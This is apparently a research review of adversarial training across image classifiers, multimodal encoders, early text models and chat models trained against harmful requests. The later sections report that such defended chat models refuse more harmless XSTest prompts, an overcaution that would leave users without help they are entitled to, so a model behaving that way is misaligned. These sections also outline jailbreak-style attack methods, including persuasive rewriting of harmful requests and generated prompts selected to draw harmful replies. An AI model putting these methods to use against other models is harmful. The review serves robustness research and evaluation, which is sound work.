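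Developers can also choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Another WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard, from Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), scores 93.69% on clean pictures, only 1.1 points below the ordinary network, but its robust accuracy is 63.89%, compared with 67.31% for Wang and colleagues' version. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead combines the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one. On CIFAR-100, Croce and colleagues list it at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, while the most robust single network scores 75.22% and 42.66%. The combined system thus gains nearly eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy, but it needs more computing power for every picture.

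Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, and varied how closely those pictures resembled real ones. For perfectly realistic pictures, they modelled the loss as

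$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly the loss falls as $N$ and $D$ grow. $E$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. Less realistic images raise $E$, so a developer can't fully make up for poor data by generating more of it.

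The fitted curves showed that earlier record-holders had used networks too large for their training data. With the same computing power as the previous best, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with less than a third as many weights and gained a percentage point of robust accuracy. With more computing power, they set the record in the table, raising robust accuracy from the previous record of 70.69% to 73.71%, while clean accuracy hardly changed, from 93.25% to 93.68%. Greater scale was improving robustness without further reducing clean accuracy, but it was no longer recovering much of the clean accuracy already lost.

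### A ceiling near 90%

The same curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching that accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

They then tested whether people would do better. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under attack, and three members of the team tried to label those. If people labelled the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. With the invalid pictures removed, the network scored 79.49% and people 96.46%.

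Three researchers from one team are a very small sample, and the attacks targeted the network, so the figures don't show how well people would perform against attacks designed for them. But the invalid pictures suggest a direct way for adversarial training to lower clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training create such pictures too. If an attack makes a horse look like a deer and the network is still trained to answer "horse", the network is learning a wrong label. Yang and colleagues' finding that image classes lie far apart doesn't rule this out, because they measured distances between pictures in the datasets, and a much smaller change to a picture of a horse may be enough for a person to call it something else.

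Robust networks may still classify images differently from people, even though the two ceilings are close. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on pictures designed to separate it from another. That average is partly a result of the design, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers must match each person's choice. The more informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the rest. The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not involved in generating the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one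 another 81.3% of the time.

### Adversarial images that improve accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained a classifier on adversarial pictures as well as clean ones to make it more accurate on clean pictures. Their method, AdvProp, changes batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs using their mean and variance over a batch of pictures. Adversarial pictures produce different means and variances from clean ones, so a single set of statistics fits neither well. AdvProp keeps a separate set for adversarial pictures during training, shares all the other weights, and uses only the clean set when the network is deployed.

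AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a strong classifier at the time, by 0.7 points. The gain was 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong. Both gains are relative to the same network trained only on clean pictures, which took less computation because AdvProp also has to generate and train on the attacked copies. The result shows that adversarial pictures contain something useful for ordinary recognition, and that part of the usual loss of accuracy comes from using the same normalization statistics for both kinds of picture. It doesn't show that a network can be made robust without losing accuracy, since Xie and colleagues were aiming for accuracy, not resistance to attack.

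Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, transferred robust ImageNet networks to 12 other datasets, either retraining only the final layer or continuing to train the whole network. The robust networks often did better on the new task than ordinary ones of the same architecture, despite doing worse on ImageNet itself. One plausible reason is that the fragile patterns an ordinary network relies on are specific to ImageNet, while the features that survive an attack are useful more widely.

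Salman and colleagues compared their robust networks with an ordinary ImageNet network transferred in the same way. The comparison somewhat favors the robust networks, because they were trained at several perturbation sizes and the best size varied widely between datasets. A developer who had to pick one size in advance might gain less.

Robust networks also do not perform better under every change in the data. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, and the three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. They note that adversarial training does help on average across the benchmark's many kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, but accuracy on clean images alone does not show these losses or gains.

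### Hardened image encoders in language models

Many language models that accept images use a separate encoder to turn each image into embeddings, which the language model processes alongside text. An attacker can therefore alter an image to change what the model writes. The usual defence is to train the encoder adversarially and put it back into the model, leaving the language part unchanged.

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, measured how much hardening the CLIP encoder reduces the performance of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that uses it. The table gives their results for the original encoder and three hardened ones. Caption scores measure overlap with human-written captions and can exceed 100. Question-answering scores are percentages.

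| Encoder | Captions, COCO | Captions, Flickr30k | Questions about text in pictures | General questions | COCO under attack (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1 | 74.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA | 98.4 | 57.1 | 24.1 | 66.9 | 30.3 |
| FARE | 109.9 | 71.1 | 31.9 | 71.7 | 31.0 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 75.9 | 35.5 | 73.6 | 47.6 |

TeCoA trains the encoder to match attacked pictures with the right text, which changes its representations considerably. FARE keeps the representation of each attacked picture close to the one that the original CLIP gives the clean picture, and it reduces performance less. With both methods, performance falls proportionally most on questions that require reading text in the picture, by 35% for TeCoA and 14% for FARE, compared with 10% and 4% on general questions. An encoder that learns to ignore small changes may also stop using fine details such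 as small letters.

AdPO adds an explicit incentive to keep performance on clean pictures. A small vision-language model describes each clean picture and its attacked copy. Training then makes the first description more likely for the clean picture and the second less likely for the attacked copy. Another part of the objective rewards describing the attacked copy correctly. Clean pictures therefore play much the same role as a chat model's retain set. Scores on clean pictures are within two points of the original encoder's on all four tests. Liu and colleagues evaluated only 500 pictures per dataset, so the 0.2-point difference on COCO is too small to be meaningful.

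The models were less robust under a stronger test. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked them in several stages, using several reference answers for each picture. AdPO still did better than FARE, but both remained weak. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the encoder stay close to CLIP's original representations, which keeps it compatible with an existing language model but limits how robust it can become.

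One experiment replaced the CLIP image encoder with robust encoders and trained the language model to work with them. The replacements came from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which used attacks throughout pretraining on a web-scale collection of captioned pictures. With a replacement the same size as CLIP, the average caption score on clean pictures was 96.1, compared with 100.3 for CLIP, and question-answering accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 54.5%. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, the caption score was 41.6, compared with 1.1 for CLIP. A larger robust encoder matched CLIP's caption score on clean pictures. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the encoders learned from different data, but they show that a model can be far more robust and almost as capable if attacks are part of large-scale pretraining.

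Malik and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test. They took the model with the same-sized robust encoder and repeated its instruction tuning, the stage in which it learns to follow requests about pictures, this time attacking the pictures. Compared with tuning without attacks, this lowered the caption score on clean pictures from 96.1 to 92.1 and the question-answering score from 51.9% to 49.4%. Under the strongest attack, it raised the caption score from 41.6 to 43.5 and the question-answering score from 25.9% to 30.2%.

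The same adversarial tuning with the original CLIP encoder lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and question answering from 54.5% to 36.5%, yet robustness to the strongest attack was zero. The encoder stayed fixed during tuning, so the language model had to produce the right answer from representations that the attack had already distorted. It probably learned to rely less on the image. Adversarial training can therefore reduce ability without adding any robustness if the part of the model being trained cannot resist the attack.

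### What carries over to text

Most robust image classifiers train on attacked pictures from the start, so they never learn the fragile features that ordinary networks use. A chat model acquires its knowledge in ordinary pretraining and trains against attacks only in a much shorter fine-tuning stage, which is a reason to expect it to lose less capability. But the CLIP-based model collapsed during fine-tuning, so learning an ability beforehand does not protect it.

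Image training also perturbs every input, whereas refusal training limits the adversary to a small set of prompts. The losses of 2 to 14 points in the matched image comparisons therefore poorly predict how refusal training will affect exam scores. They are more relevant to prompt injection, where an attacker may tamper with any document the model reads during ordinary work.

Image and text models differ in how much robustness they gain from adversarial training, as well as in how much accuracy they lose. Altinisik and colleagues cite typical robustness gains of about 40 points for classifiers on CIFAR-10 and about 10 points for encoder models that sort news articles by topic. An early text model that lost no clean accuracy may have kept it because training changed the model less.

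An image classifier must choose one of its fixed labels, so flawed training data leads to wrong labels, whereas in a chat model it may lead to refusals. An adversary might alter a harmful request until it is harmless or meaningless, just as it might alter a picture of a horse until it no longer looks like one. If the chat model is still trained to refuse the altered request, it learns to refuse requests that it should answer. Adding more pictures of horses and deer helps a classifier because each has a known label, but for a chat model, someone must first decide which requests deserve an answer and what a good answer would be.

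## Experiments on early text models, where adversarial training raised accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on clean inputs, but between 2016 and 2020, several teams found that it raised accuracy in text models. Most of these teams wanted to improve performance on ordinary text rather than resist attacks.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

An adversary can't change a word by a small amount, as it can a pixel, so it might swap one word for another. The swap may change what the sentence means, and Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *FreeLB* that it is hard to know without human checking whether the original label still fits.

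Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) got round this in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* by perturbing embeddings, a technique that later teams adapted to train chat models against harmful requests. With 256 numbers per word, a 20-word sentence becomes 5,120 numbers, which an adversary can shift as smoothly as pixels. It first computes the gradient $g$ of the loss, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. Miyato and colleagues' adversary takes one step of fixed length in that direction. Zhu and colleagues' adversary takes several, as Mądry and colleagues' does for images:

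$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\, g/\|g\|\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the length of each step, $\epsilon$ is the limit on the length of the total perturbation, and $\Pi$ scales any longer perturbation back to that limit. Suppose the gradient is (3, −4), the step length is 0.1 and the limit is 0.15. The first step shifts the embedding by (0.06, −0.08). A second step in the same direction would bring the total to (0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.2, so $\Pi$ scales it back to (0.09, −0.12).

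A perturbed embedding usually matches no real word, so an attacker who can only type text could not submit it. Miyato and colleagues therefore presented their method purely as regularisation, a way to keep a model from fitting noise in its training data. On IMDB film reviews, adversarial training cut a classifier's error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. A variant called virtual adversarial training penalises any change that the perturbation causes in the model's prediction. Because this requires no labels, the variant could also train on unlabelled reviews, and it reduced the error rate to 5.91%.

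Adversarial training also changed the word embeddings. Before training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", presumably because the two words appear in similar sentences. Afterwards it was the nineteenth, so a small shift in the embedding of "good" could no longer turn it into "bad".

Too much smoothing could reduce accuracy, however. On a set of short reviews with fewer than 10,000 labelled examples and almost 8 million unlabelled ones, the virtual variant raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty on unlabelled text outweighed the incentive to classify the labelled examples correctly.

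### Gains in language modelling and fine-tuning

*Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (Wang, Gong and Liu, 2019) applied the idea to models that predict the next word. Such a model summarises the preceding text as a vector $h$ and scores each candidate word by taking the dot product of $h$ and that word's output embedding. During training, the adversary shifts the correct word's embedding by up to $\epsilon$. The most damaging shift is $-\epsilon h/\|h\|$, which lowers the word's score by $\epsilon\|h\|$. This formula gives the shift directly, without a search, so the method adds almost no computing time. If the correct word scores 5 and its closest rival scores 4.5, a penalty of 1 lowers the correct word's score to 4, below its rival's. Training must then widen the gap, which pushes the embeddings of different words apart.

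Wang and colleagues measured the benefit in perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity fell from 57.3 to 55.0 on Penn Treebank, which has about a million words of training text, and from 65.8 to 61.6 on WikiText-2, which has two million. A different model trained on 103 million words improved from 33.0 to 31.6. Some of the improvement may have come from the small amount of random noise they also added to the input embeddings.

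Zhu and colleagues applied adversarial training to fine-tuning, in which a pretrained encoder learns a particular task from labelled examples. Their method, FreeLB, trains on the perturbed embeddings from every step of the adversary's search instead of only the last. The extra examples add very little computation because the search already computes most of the necessary gradients. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. For RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on over ten times as much text, the score rose only from 88.5 to 88.8, with both scores obtained by combining several models.

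*SMART*, by Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), adds a smoothing penalty to the ordinary loss $L(\theta)$:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\tilde{x}_i-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell_s\big(f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta)\big)$$

The term $\ell_s$ grows as the model's prediction on the perturbed text $\tilde{x}_i$ moves away from its prediction on the original $x_i$, as in TRADES, the method for image classifiers. SMART also has a second, non-adversarial penalty on large changes in the model's predictions from one update to the next. The table gives results for BERT-base.

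| Task | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,500 | 63.5 | 71.2 | 7.7 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 3,700 | 84.1 | 87.7 | 3.6 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 7,000 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 0.8 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 8,500 | 54.7 | 59.1 | 4.4 |
| SST-2 (is a film review favourable?) | 67,000 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 0.1 |
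| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 108,000 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 0.6 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 364,000 | 90.9 | 91.5 | 0.6 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 393,000 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 1.1 |

The three big gains are all on tasks with fewer than 10,000 examples, where a model with 110 million weights can easily memorise its training set. But STS-B, which is also small, gained little, and MNLI, the largest task, gained more than the other large ones.

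### Attacks during pre-training

The BERT and RoBERTa results above all come from fine-tuning. In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) also used adversarial training during pre-training, when BERT learns to fill in missing words. Their method, ALUM, uses the same kind of smoothing penalty as SMART. They preferred this penalty to training on the worst-case loss because a blank often has several acceptable answers, which makes the "right" word a noisy label.

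Researchers trained BERT-base on Wikipedia for a million steps and switched the adversary on for the second half. They estimated that an adversarial step took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, so they also trained a control without the adversary for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long as the adversarial run. They then fine-tuned all the models in the ordinary way.

| Test | BERT, 1 million steps | BERT, 1.6 million steps | ALUM, 1 million steps |
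|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (questions about a passage) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (some questions have no answer) | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| SQuAD with a distracting sentence added | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

Longer training accounts for almost half of the apparent gain on SQuAD 1.1 and about a third on SQuAD 2.0. The rest is good evidence that adversarial training helped, because the control was fair. If each adversarial step takes 1.5 times the compute of an ordinary step, ALUM's run would equal only 1.25 million ordinary steps. Liu and colleagues also report that each adversarial step needs two more forward passes and one more backward pass. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the run equals about 1.67 million ordinary steps, which is still close to the control.

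Liu and colleagues next continued the pre-training of RoBERTa-large for 100,000 steps. Without adversarial training, accuracy barely changed, going from 90.2% to 90.3% on MNLI and from 96.4% to 96.3% on SST-2. With ALUM, their adversarial method, the scores were 90.9% and 96.6%. Each adversarial step used more computing power, but more ordinary training would probably not have matched these scores, since the extra 100,000 steps hadn't helped. Across eight GLUE tasks, ALUM beat RoBERTa's published scores on six, tied on one and did slightly worse on STS-B. However, they ran the non-adversarial control on only two of these tasks, and most of the differences are under a point.

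### Accuracy and robustness from different methods

ALUM improved scores on ordinary questions and on questions with distractors. The distractors were a fixed set, so the second result doesn't show whether ALUM makes models robust to attacks that search for their weaknesses. Altinisik and colleagues used this harder kind of test on BERT models that classify film reviews. Four attacks replaced words to try to change the model's answer, and the table gives their average success rate.

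| Training | Accuracy, IMDB | Accuracy, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR | Minutes to train, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 85.3 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 79 |
| Augmented data, SSMBA | 93.5 | 85.2 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 113 |
| Augmented data, back-translation | 93.4 | 85.0 | 41.6 | 56.5 | 211 |
| Word replacement, A2T | 92.6 | 83.6 | 59.5 | 56.1 | 1,601 |
| Word replacement, A2T-MLM | 92.7 | 83.9 | 49.2 | 57.2 | 1,494 |
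| Word replacement, BERT-Attack | 92.6 | 84.6 | 52.6 | 56.1 | 1,495 |
| Embeddings, PGD-AT | 93.8 | 86.6 | 66.2 | 60.5 | 158 |
| Embeddings, LDS | 93.2 | 86.5 | 71.4 | 61.5 | 163 |

PGD-AT, which trains on worst-case embeddings much as FreeLB does, was the most accurate on both datasets, but it made the IMDB model slightly easier to attack. Training on replaced words made models harder to attack but less accurate. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to wrong labels, because a replacement word can change the sentiment of a review while the training label stays the same. The embedding perturbations were far too small to turn one word into another, so the labels stayed correct, but the model got little training against whole-word changes.

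Zhu and colleagues had reported that FreeLB also increased robustness, and by their measure it did. The largest rise in loss that an embedding perturbation could cause on RTE fell by about 40%. Altinisik and colleagues' results show that this kind of robustness may help little against an attacker who types real words.

Back-translation, which rewords a review by translating it into another language and back, gave the lowest attack success rate on IMDB and barely reduced accuracy. For this task, a developer could therefore get most of the available robustness by training on varied paraphrases, without an adversary, in about a seventh of the time word-replacement training takes.

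Embedding perturbations also helped less consistently than the PGD-AT row suggests. LDS, which uses a smoothing penalty like SMART's, slightly lowered accuracy on IMDB. When Altinisik and colleagues used LDS to train a model on MR and tested it on Yelp reviews, it scored 81.8%, compared with 87.1% for ordinary training and 88.2% for PGD-AT. All of these results come from a small BERT model classifying sentiment, so they are weak evidence about effects on knowledge or reasoning.

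### Whether the adversary is needed

The usual explanation for the gains is that smoothing reduces overfitting. A model that must give the same answer throughout a small region around each example can't rely on tiny details of that example. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that their adversarially trained models had a higher error on training text but a lower one on new text. SMART's large gains on small datasets also fit this explanation.

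If that is all the adversary does, a form of smoothing that needs less computation might work as well. Jiang and colleagues' tests suggest that it sometimes does. Without the adversarial penalty, SMART scored 70.8% on RTE, compared with 71.2% for the full method and 63.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. On MNLI, however, removing the penalty lowered the score from 85.6% to 84.8%, close to the 84.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. The adversary therefore contributed most of the gain on the task with the most data, which is hard to explain by memorisation of a small training set.

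As a more direct control, Miyato and colleagues replaced their adversarial perturbations with random noise, which helped much less. On IMDB, random noise reduced the error from 7.39% to 7.20%, while adversarial perturbations reduced it to 6.21%. When training included unlabelled reviews, the error was 6.78% with random noise and 5.91% with adversarial perturbations. They attribute the difference to the number of dimensions. An average IMDB review has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, or about 61,000 in total. In a space that large, typically only about 0.4% of a random shift's length lies along the direction that raises the loss fastest, whereas the whole adversarial shift does.

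Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*. Their method, R3F, keeps SMART's penalty on changed predictions but draws the perturbation at random. It takes about a third more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, while SMART and FreeLB take at least twice as much. In ten runs on each of three tasks, R3F had a higher median and a higher best score than SMART.

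Aghajanyan and colleagues' comparison of R3F with FreeLB is less convincing. R3F scored 71.2 on CoLA and FreeLB 71.1, but R3F's score is the best of ten runs and FreeLB's is the median of five. They also found that training for longer and correcting a flaw in the optimiser raised the CoLA score of ordinary fine-tuning from RoBERTa's published 68.0 to 69.4. Some of the gains that earlier papers credited to adversarial training may therefore reflect weak baselines.

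They also tested whether smoothing protects abilities that fine-tuning doesn't target. After fine-tuning RoBERTa to classify film reviews, they froze it and trained only a simple final layer for each of six other tasks. The model with ordinary fine-tuning did worst. SMART preserved more of what the model had learned in pre-training, and one of the two random-noise methods did best on every task. This experiment comes closer to measuring general capability than accuracy on the fine-tuned task does, and here too the benefit didn't depend on an adversary.

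A recent experiment also found no advantage for adversarial training. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an encoder that assesses an argument's logic separately from its content. The encoder scored 57.53 with FreeLB, an adversarial training method, and the same with a less compute-intensive penalty on inconsistent predictions. The team dropped FreeLB when moving to a larger model because of the training time.

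### Noise in larger, generative models

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested random noise on models that write replies. During instruction tuning, the method added a random number between −1 and 1, multiplied by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$, to each entry of the embeddings, where $L$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of each embedding. This scaling keeps the total size of the noise at about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$ however long the text is.

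With GPT-4 as the judge, the noise raised the chat win rate of LLaMA-2-7B, tuned on the Alpaca dataset, from 29.8% to 64.7% against an older OpenAI model. This gain was unusually large. The gains on three other datasets were between 7 and 10 points, and when ChatGPT judged the Alpaca models, the win rate rose from 48.3% to 62.6%. Scores on MMLU, ARC and two other multiple-choice tests stayed about the same, so the noise seems to have changed how the models replied without adding knowledge.

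Much of that change was length. The average reply from the Alpaca model grew from 375 characters to 1,062, and judges tend to prefer longer replies. Jain and colleagues tested this on the older LLaMA-1:

| LLaMA-1-7B, tuned on Alpaca | Win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 32.4 | 375 |
| Ordinary tuning, forced to write longer replies | 38.6 | 1,111 |
| Ordinary tuning, asked for long, comprehensive replies | 48.0 | 621 |
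| Tuning with noise | 62.0 | 1,058 |

Length alone clearly doesn't explain the gain, but neither control shows how much it contributes. Forcing a model to continue after it has finished tends to produce padding, and when the model was asked for longer replies, they were still much shorter than the noisy model's. Human judges also preferred the noisy model's replies in 88 of the 118 comparisons that weren't ties, but the judges were the paper's own authors.

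Jain and colleagues also compared random noise with FreeLB, an adversarial training method. For LLaMA-1-7B fine-tuned on another dataset, the win rate was 62.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 63.5% with FreeLB and 67.5% with random noise. They had tuned FreeLB's settings, so the comparison was reasonably fair to it. But they chose the noise level by its score on the same chat test, and the win rate favors longer answers, which makes it a poor measure of general ability.

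None of these experiments shows whether adversarial training in embedding space would make a large generative model more capable. The adversarially trained models that improved on knowledge or comprehension tests were encoders with at most a few hundred million weights, and Wang and colleagues' models for Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 had only 22 to 35 million. ALUM is the result most worth repeating at a larger scale, because it beat a control with similar training time and its gains appeared before any adversarial fine-tuning. However, its models were trained on the same text many times, and a model trained on most of its text only once or twice has less overfitting for adversarial training to prevent.

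## Experiments on chat models trained to withstand harmful requests

Training on perturbed embeddings often made encoders such as BERT more accurate. Chat models trained this way to refuse harmful requests have mostly kept their knowledge, with exam scores usually falling by less than three points. However, they refuse many more harmless requests and often write worse replies.

The public experiments use open models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 32 billion weights, even in papers from 2026.

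### Away from the harmful reply, towards a refusal

Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a reply $y$ that complies with it, and a refusal $y_r$. Once the adversary has found a perturbation $\delta$ of the request's embeddings that makes $y$ more likely, the outer step changes the weights $\theta$ to lower

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_r\mid x+\delta).$$

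Minimising the first term makes the harmful reply less likely, and minimising the second makes the refusal more likely. Suppose that, under attack, the model gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.4 and the refusal 0.3, for a loss of 0.29. If training changes these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.8, the loss drops to −2.77.

The first term has no lower limit, so the loss keeps falling as the harmful reply's probability approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models stopped answering harmless requests when training pushed this probability too low. Their method therefore shrinks the term's gradient to a thousandth of its size once the log-probability of the harmful reply drops below −5. Hu and colleagues removed this cut-off because their models were more robust without it.

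Both teams take their retain set from UltraChat, a large collection of conversations that researchers generated with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Xhonneux and colleagues train the model to reproduce its replies, while Hu and colleagues' penalty is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model, $p_{\theta_0}$. If the original model began an answer with probability 0.9 and a refusal with probability 0.1, and the new one gives each 0.5, the penalty is 0.37. It is zero if the predictions haven't changed.

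Training a model to imitate ChatGPT's replies can make it copy them even where its own were better, while the KL penalty preserves the model's own replies. Neither method does much to teach the model how to handle harmless requests that sound dangerous, because ordinary conversations presumably contain few of them.

### How the methods differ

| Method | What the adversary changes | What protects ordinary behaviour |
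|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (2024) | Characters added after the request | Imitating ordinary conversations |
| CAT (2024) | The request's embeddings | Imitating ordinary conversations |
| CAPO (2024) | The request's embeddings | Comparison with the original model; no retain set |
| Latent adversarial training (2024) | Embeddings and inner layers | KL penalty, or imitation |
| MixAT (2025) | Wording, then embeddings | Imitating ordinary conversations |
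| DAT (2026) | Wording, then embeddings | KL penalty |
| WARDEN (2026) | Same as the method it modifies | Same as the method it modifies |

R2D2, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, was the first of these methods to work well, but its search over characters is slow. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that a full R2D2 run takes about 166 million passes through the model, compared with 234,000 for their own method, CAT.

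CAPO, their other method, limits how strongly the model should prefer refusing. It minimises $(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, where $h$ is the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the odds of refusing rather than complying. This factor compares the trained model under attack with the original model on the unaltered request. With $\beta=0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2, so the odds should rise by a factor of about 7.4. Overshooting the target increases the loss as much as falling short by the same amount.

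In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to rewrite harmful requests in persuasive language. The adversary perturbs the embeddings of a rewritten request half the time and the embeddings of the original request the other half. They estimate that training a 7-billion-parameter model costs about $11 with MixAT and $192 with R2D2.

In their method, DAT, Hu and colleagues start from a harmful reply and use a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write 1,000 prompts that might have led to it. They keep the 16 that most reliably draw harmful replies from the model they are training, then perturb those prompts' embeddings.

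WARDEN (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*) keeps the attack unchanged but weights each example in proportion to $e^{L/\tau}$, where $L$ is the example's adversarial loss. If two examples have losses of 0 and 2, they get 12% and 88% of the weight when $\tau=1$, and 45% and 55% when $\tau=10$. One version learns $\tau$ along with the model, and another calculates the best value at every step.

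The same comparisons often include circuit breakers. This method changes the model's internal representations of harmful content so that the model breaks off harmful replies, and it does not involve training against an adversary.

### Exam scores and refusals after training

Hu and colleagues tested several of these methods side by side in 2026. The last column of the table gives the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of five attacks succeeded. The other columns give the percentage of questions answered correctly or, for XSTest, the percentage of harmless requests answered.

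| Model and training | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | XSTest | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 63.8 | 81.5 | 53.0 | 66.0 | 100 |
| CAT | 63.7 | 81.0 | 52.0 | 46.4 | 88 |
| Latent adversarial training | 61.9 | 78.4 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 63.6 | 81.5 | 53.3 | 67.2 | 94 |
| MixAT, with some R2D2-style attacks | 61.2 | 82.7 | 51.3 | 45.6 | 77 |
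| DAT without the embedding adversary | 64.4 | 82.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 88 |
| DAT | 63.9 | 81.3 | 52.1 | 46.4 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, undefended | 78.9 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 74.8 | 100 |
| CAT | 78.7 | 85.6 | 60.7 | 54.4 | 93 |
| MixAT, with some R2D2-style attacks | 77.8 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 38.8 | 75 |
| DAT | 77.3 | 81.6 | 58.4 | 46.4 | 18 |

Hu and colleagues modified the original CAT method for these models by adding a KL penalty and removing the cut-off. Circuit breakers appear to avoid over-refusal entirely, but their training data included XSTest, so their XSTest score is weak evidence of how they handle new requests.

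On Llama-3-8B, DAT is far more robust than CAT but answers exactly the same share of XSTest prompts, so over-refusal doesn't rise in step with robustness. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT lowered every exam score. The difference between the two models may be due to the training settings, since the adversary took 40 steps on Qwen and 20 on Llama, and the KL penalty on Qwen had a little over half the weight it had on Llama.

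### What counts as noise

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a score near 64% has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.4 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.6 points, or less when both models answer the same questions, so CAT's 0.1-point loss on Llama-3-8B is indistinguishable from zero. The losses of 1.9 points with latent adversarial training and 2.6 points with MixAT are too large to be chance, and so is DAT's 1.6-point loss on Qwen2.5-14B. DAT's 4.6-point loss on ARC-Easy, which has 2,376 questions, is more than four standard errors.

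These calculations cover only the choice of questions. They don't show that the adversary caused the losses, because Hu and colleagues didn't train a matched control.

XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so the standard error is about 3 percentage points for each score and about 4.4 for the difference between two scores. On Llama-3-8B, CAT reduced the number of prompts answered from 165 to 116, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance. The gap between DAT with and without the embedding adversary is 18 prompts, or 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

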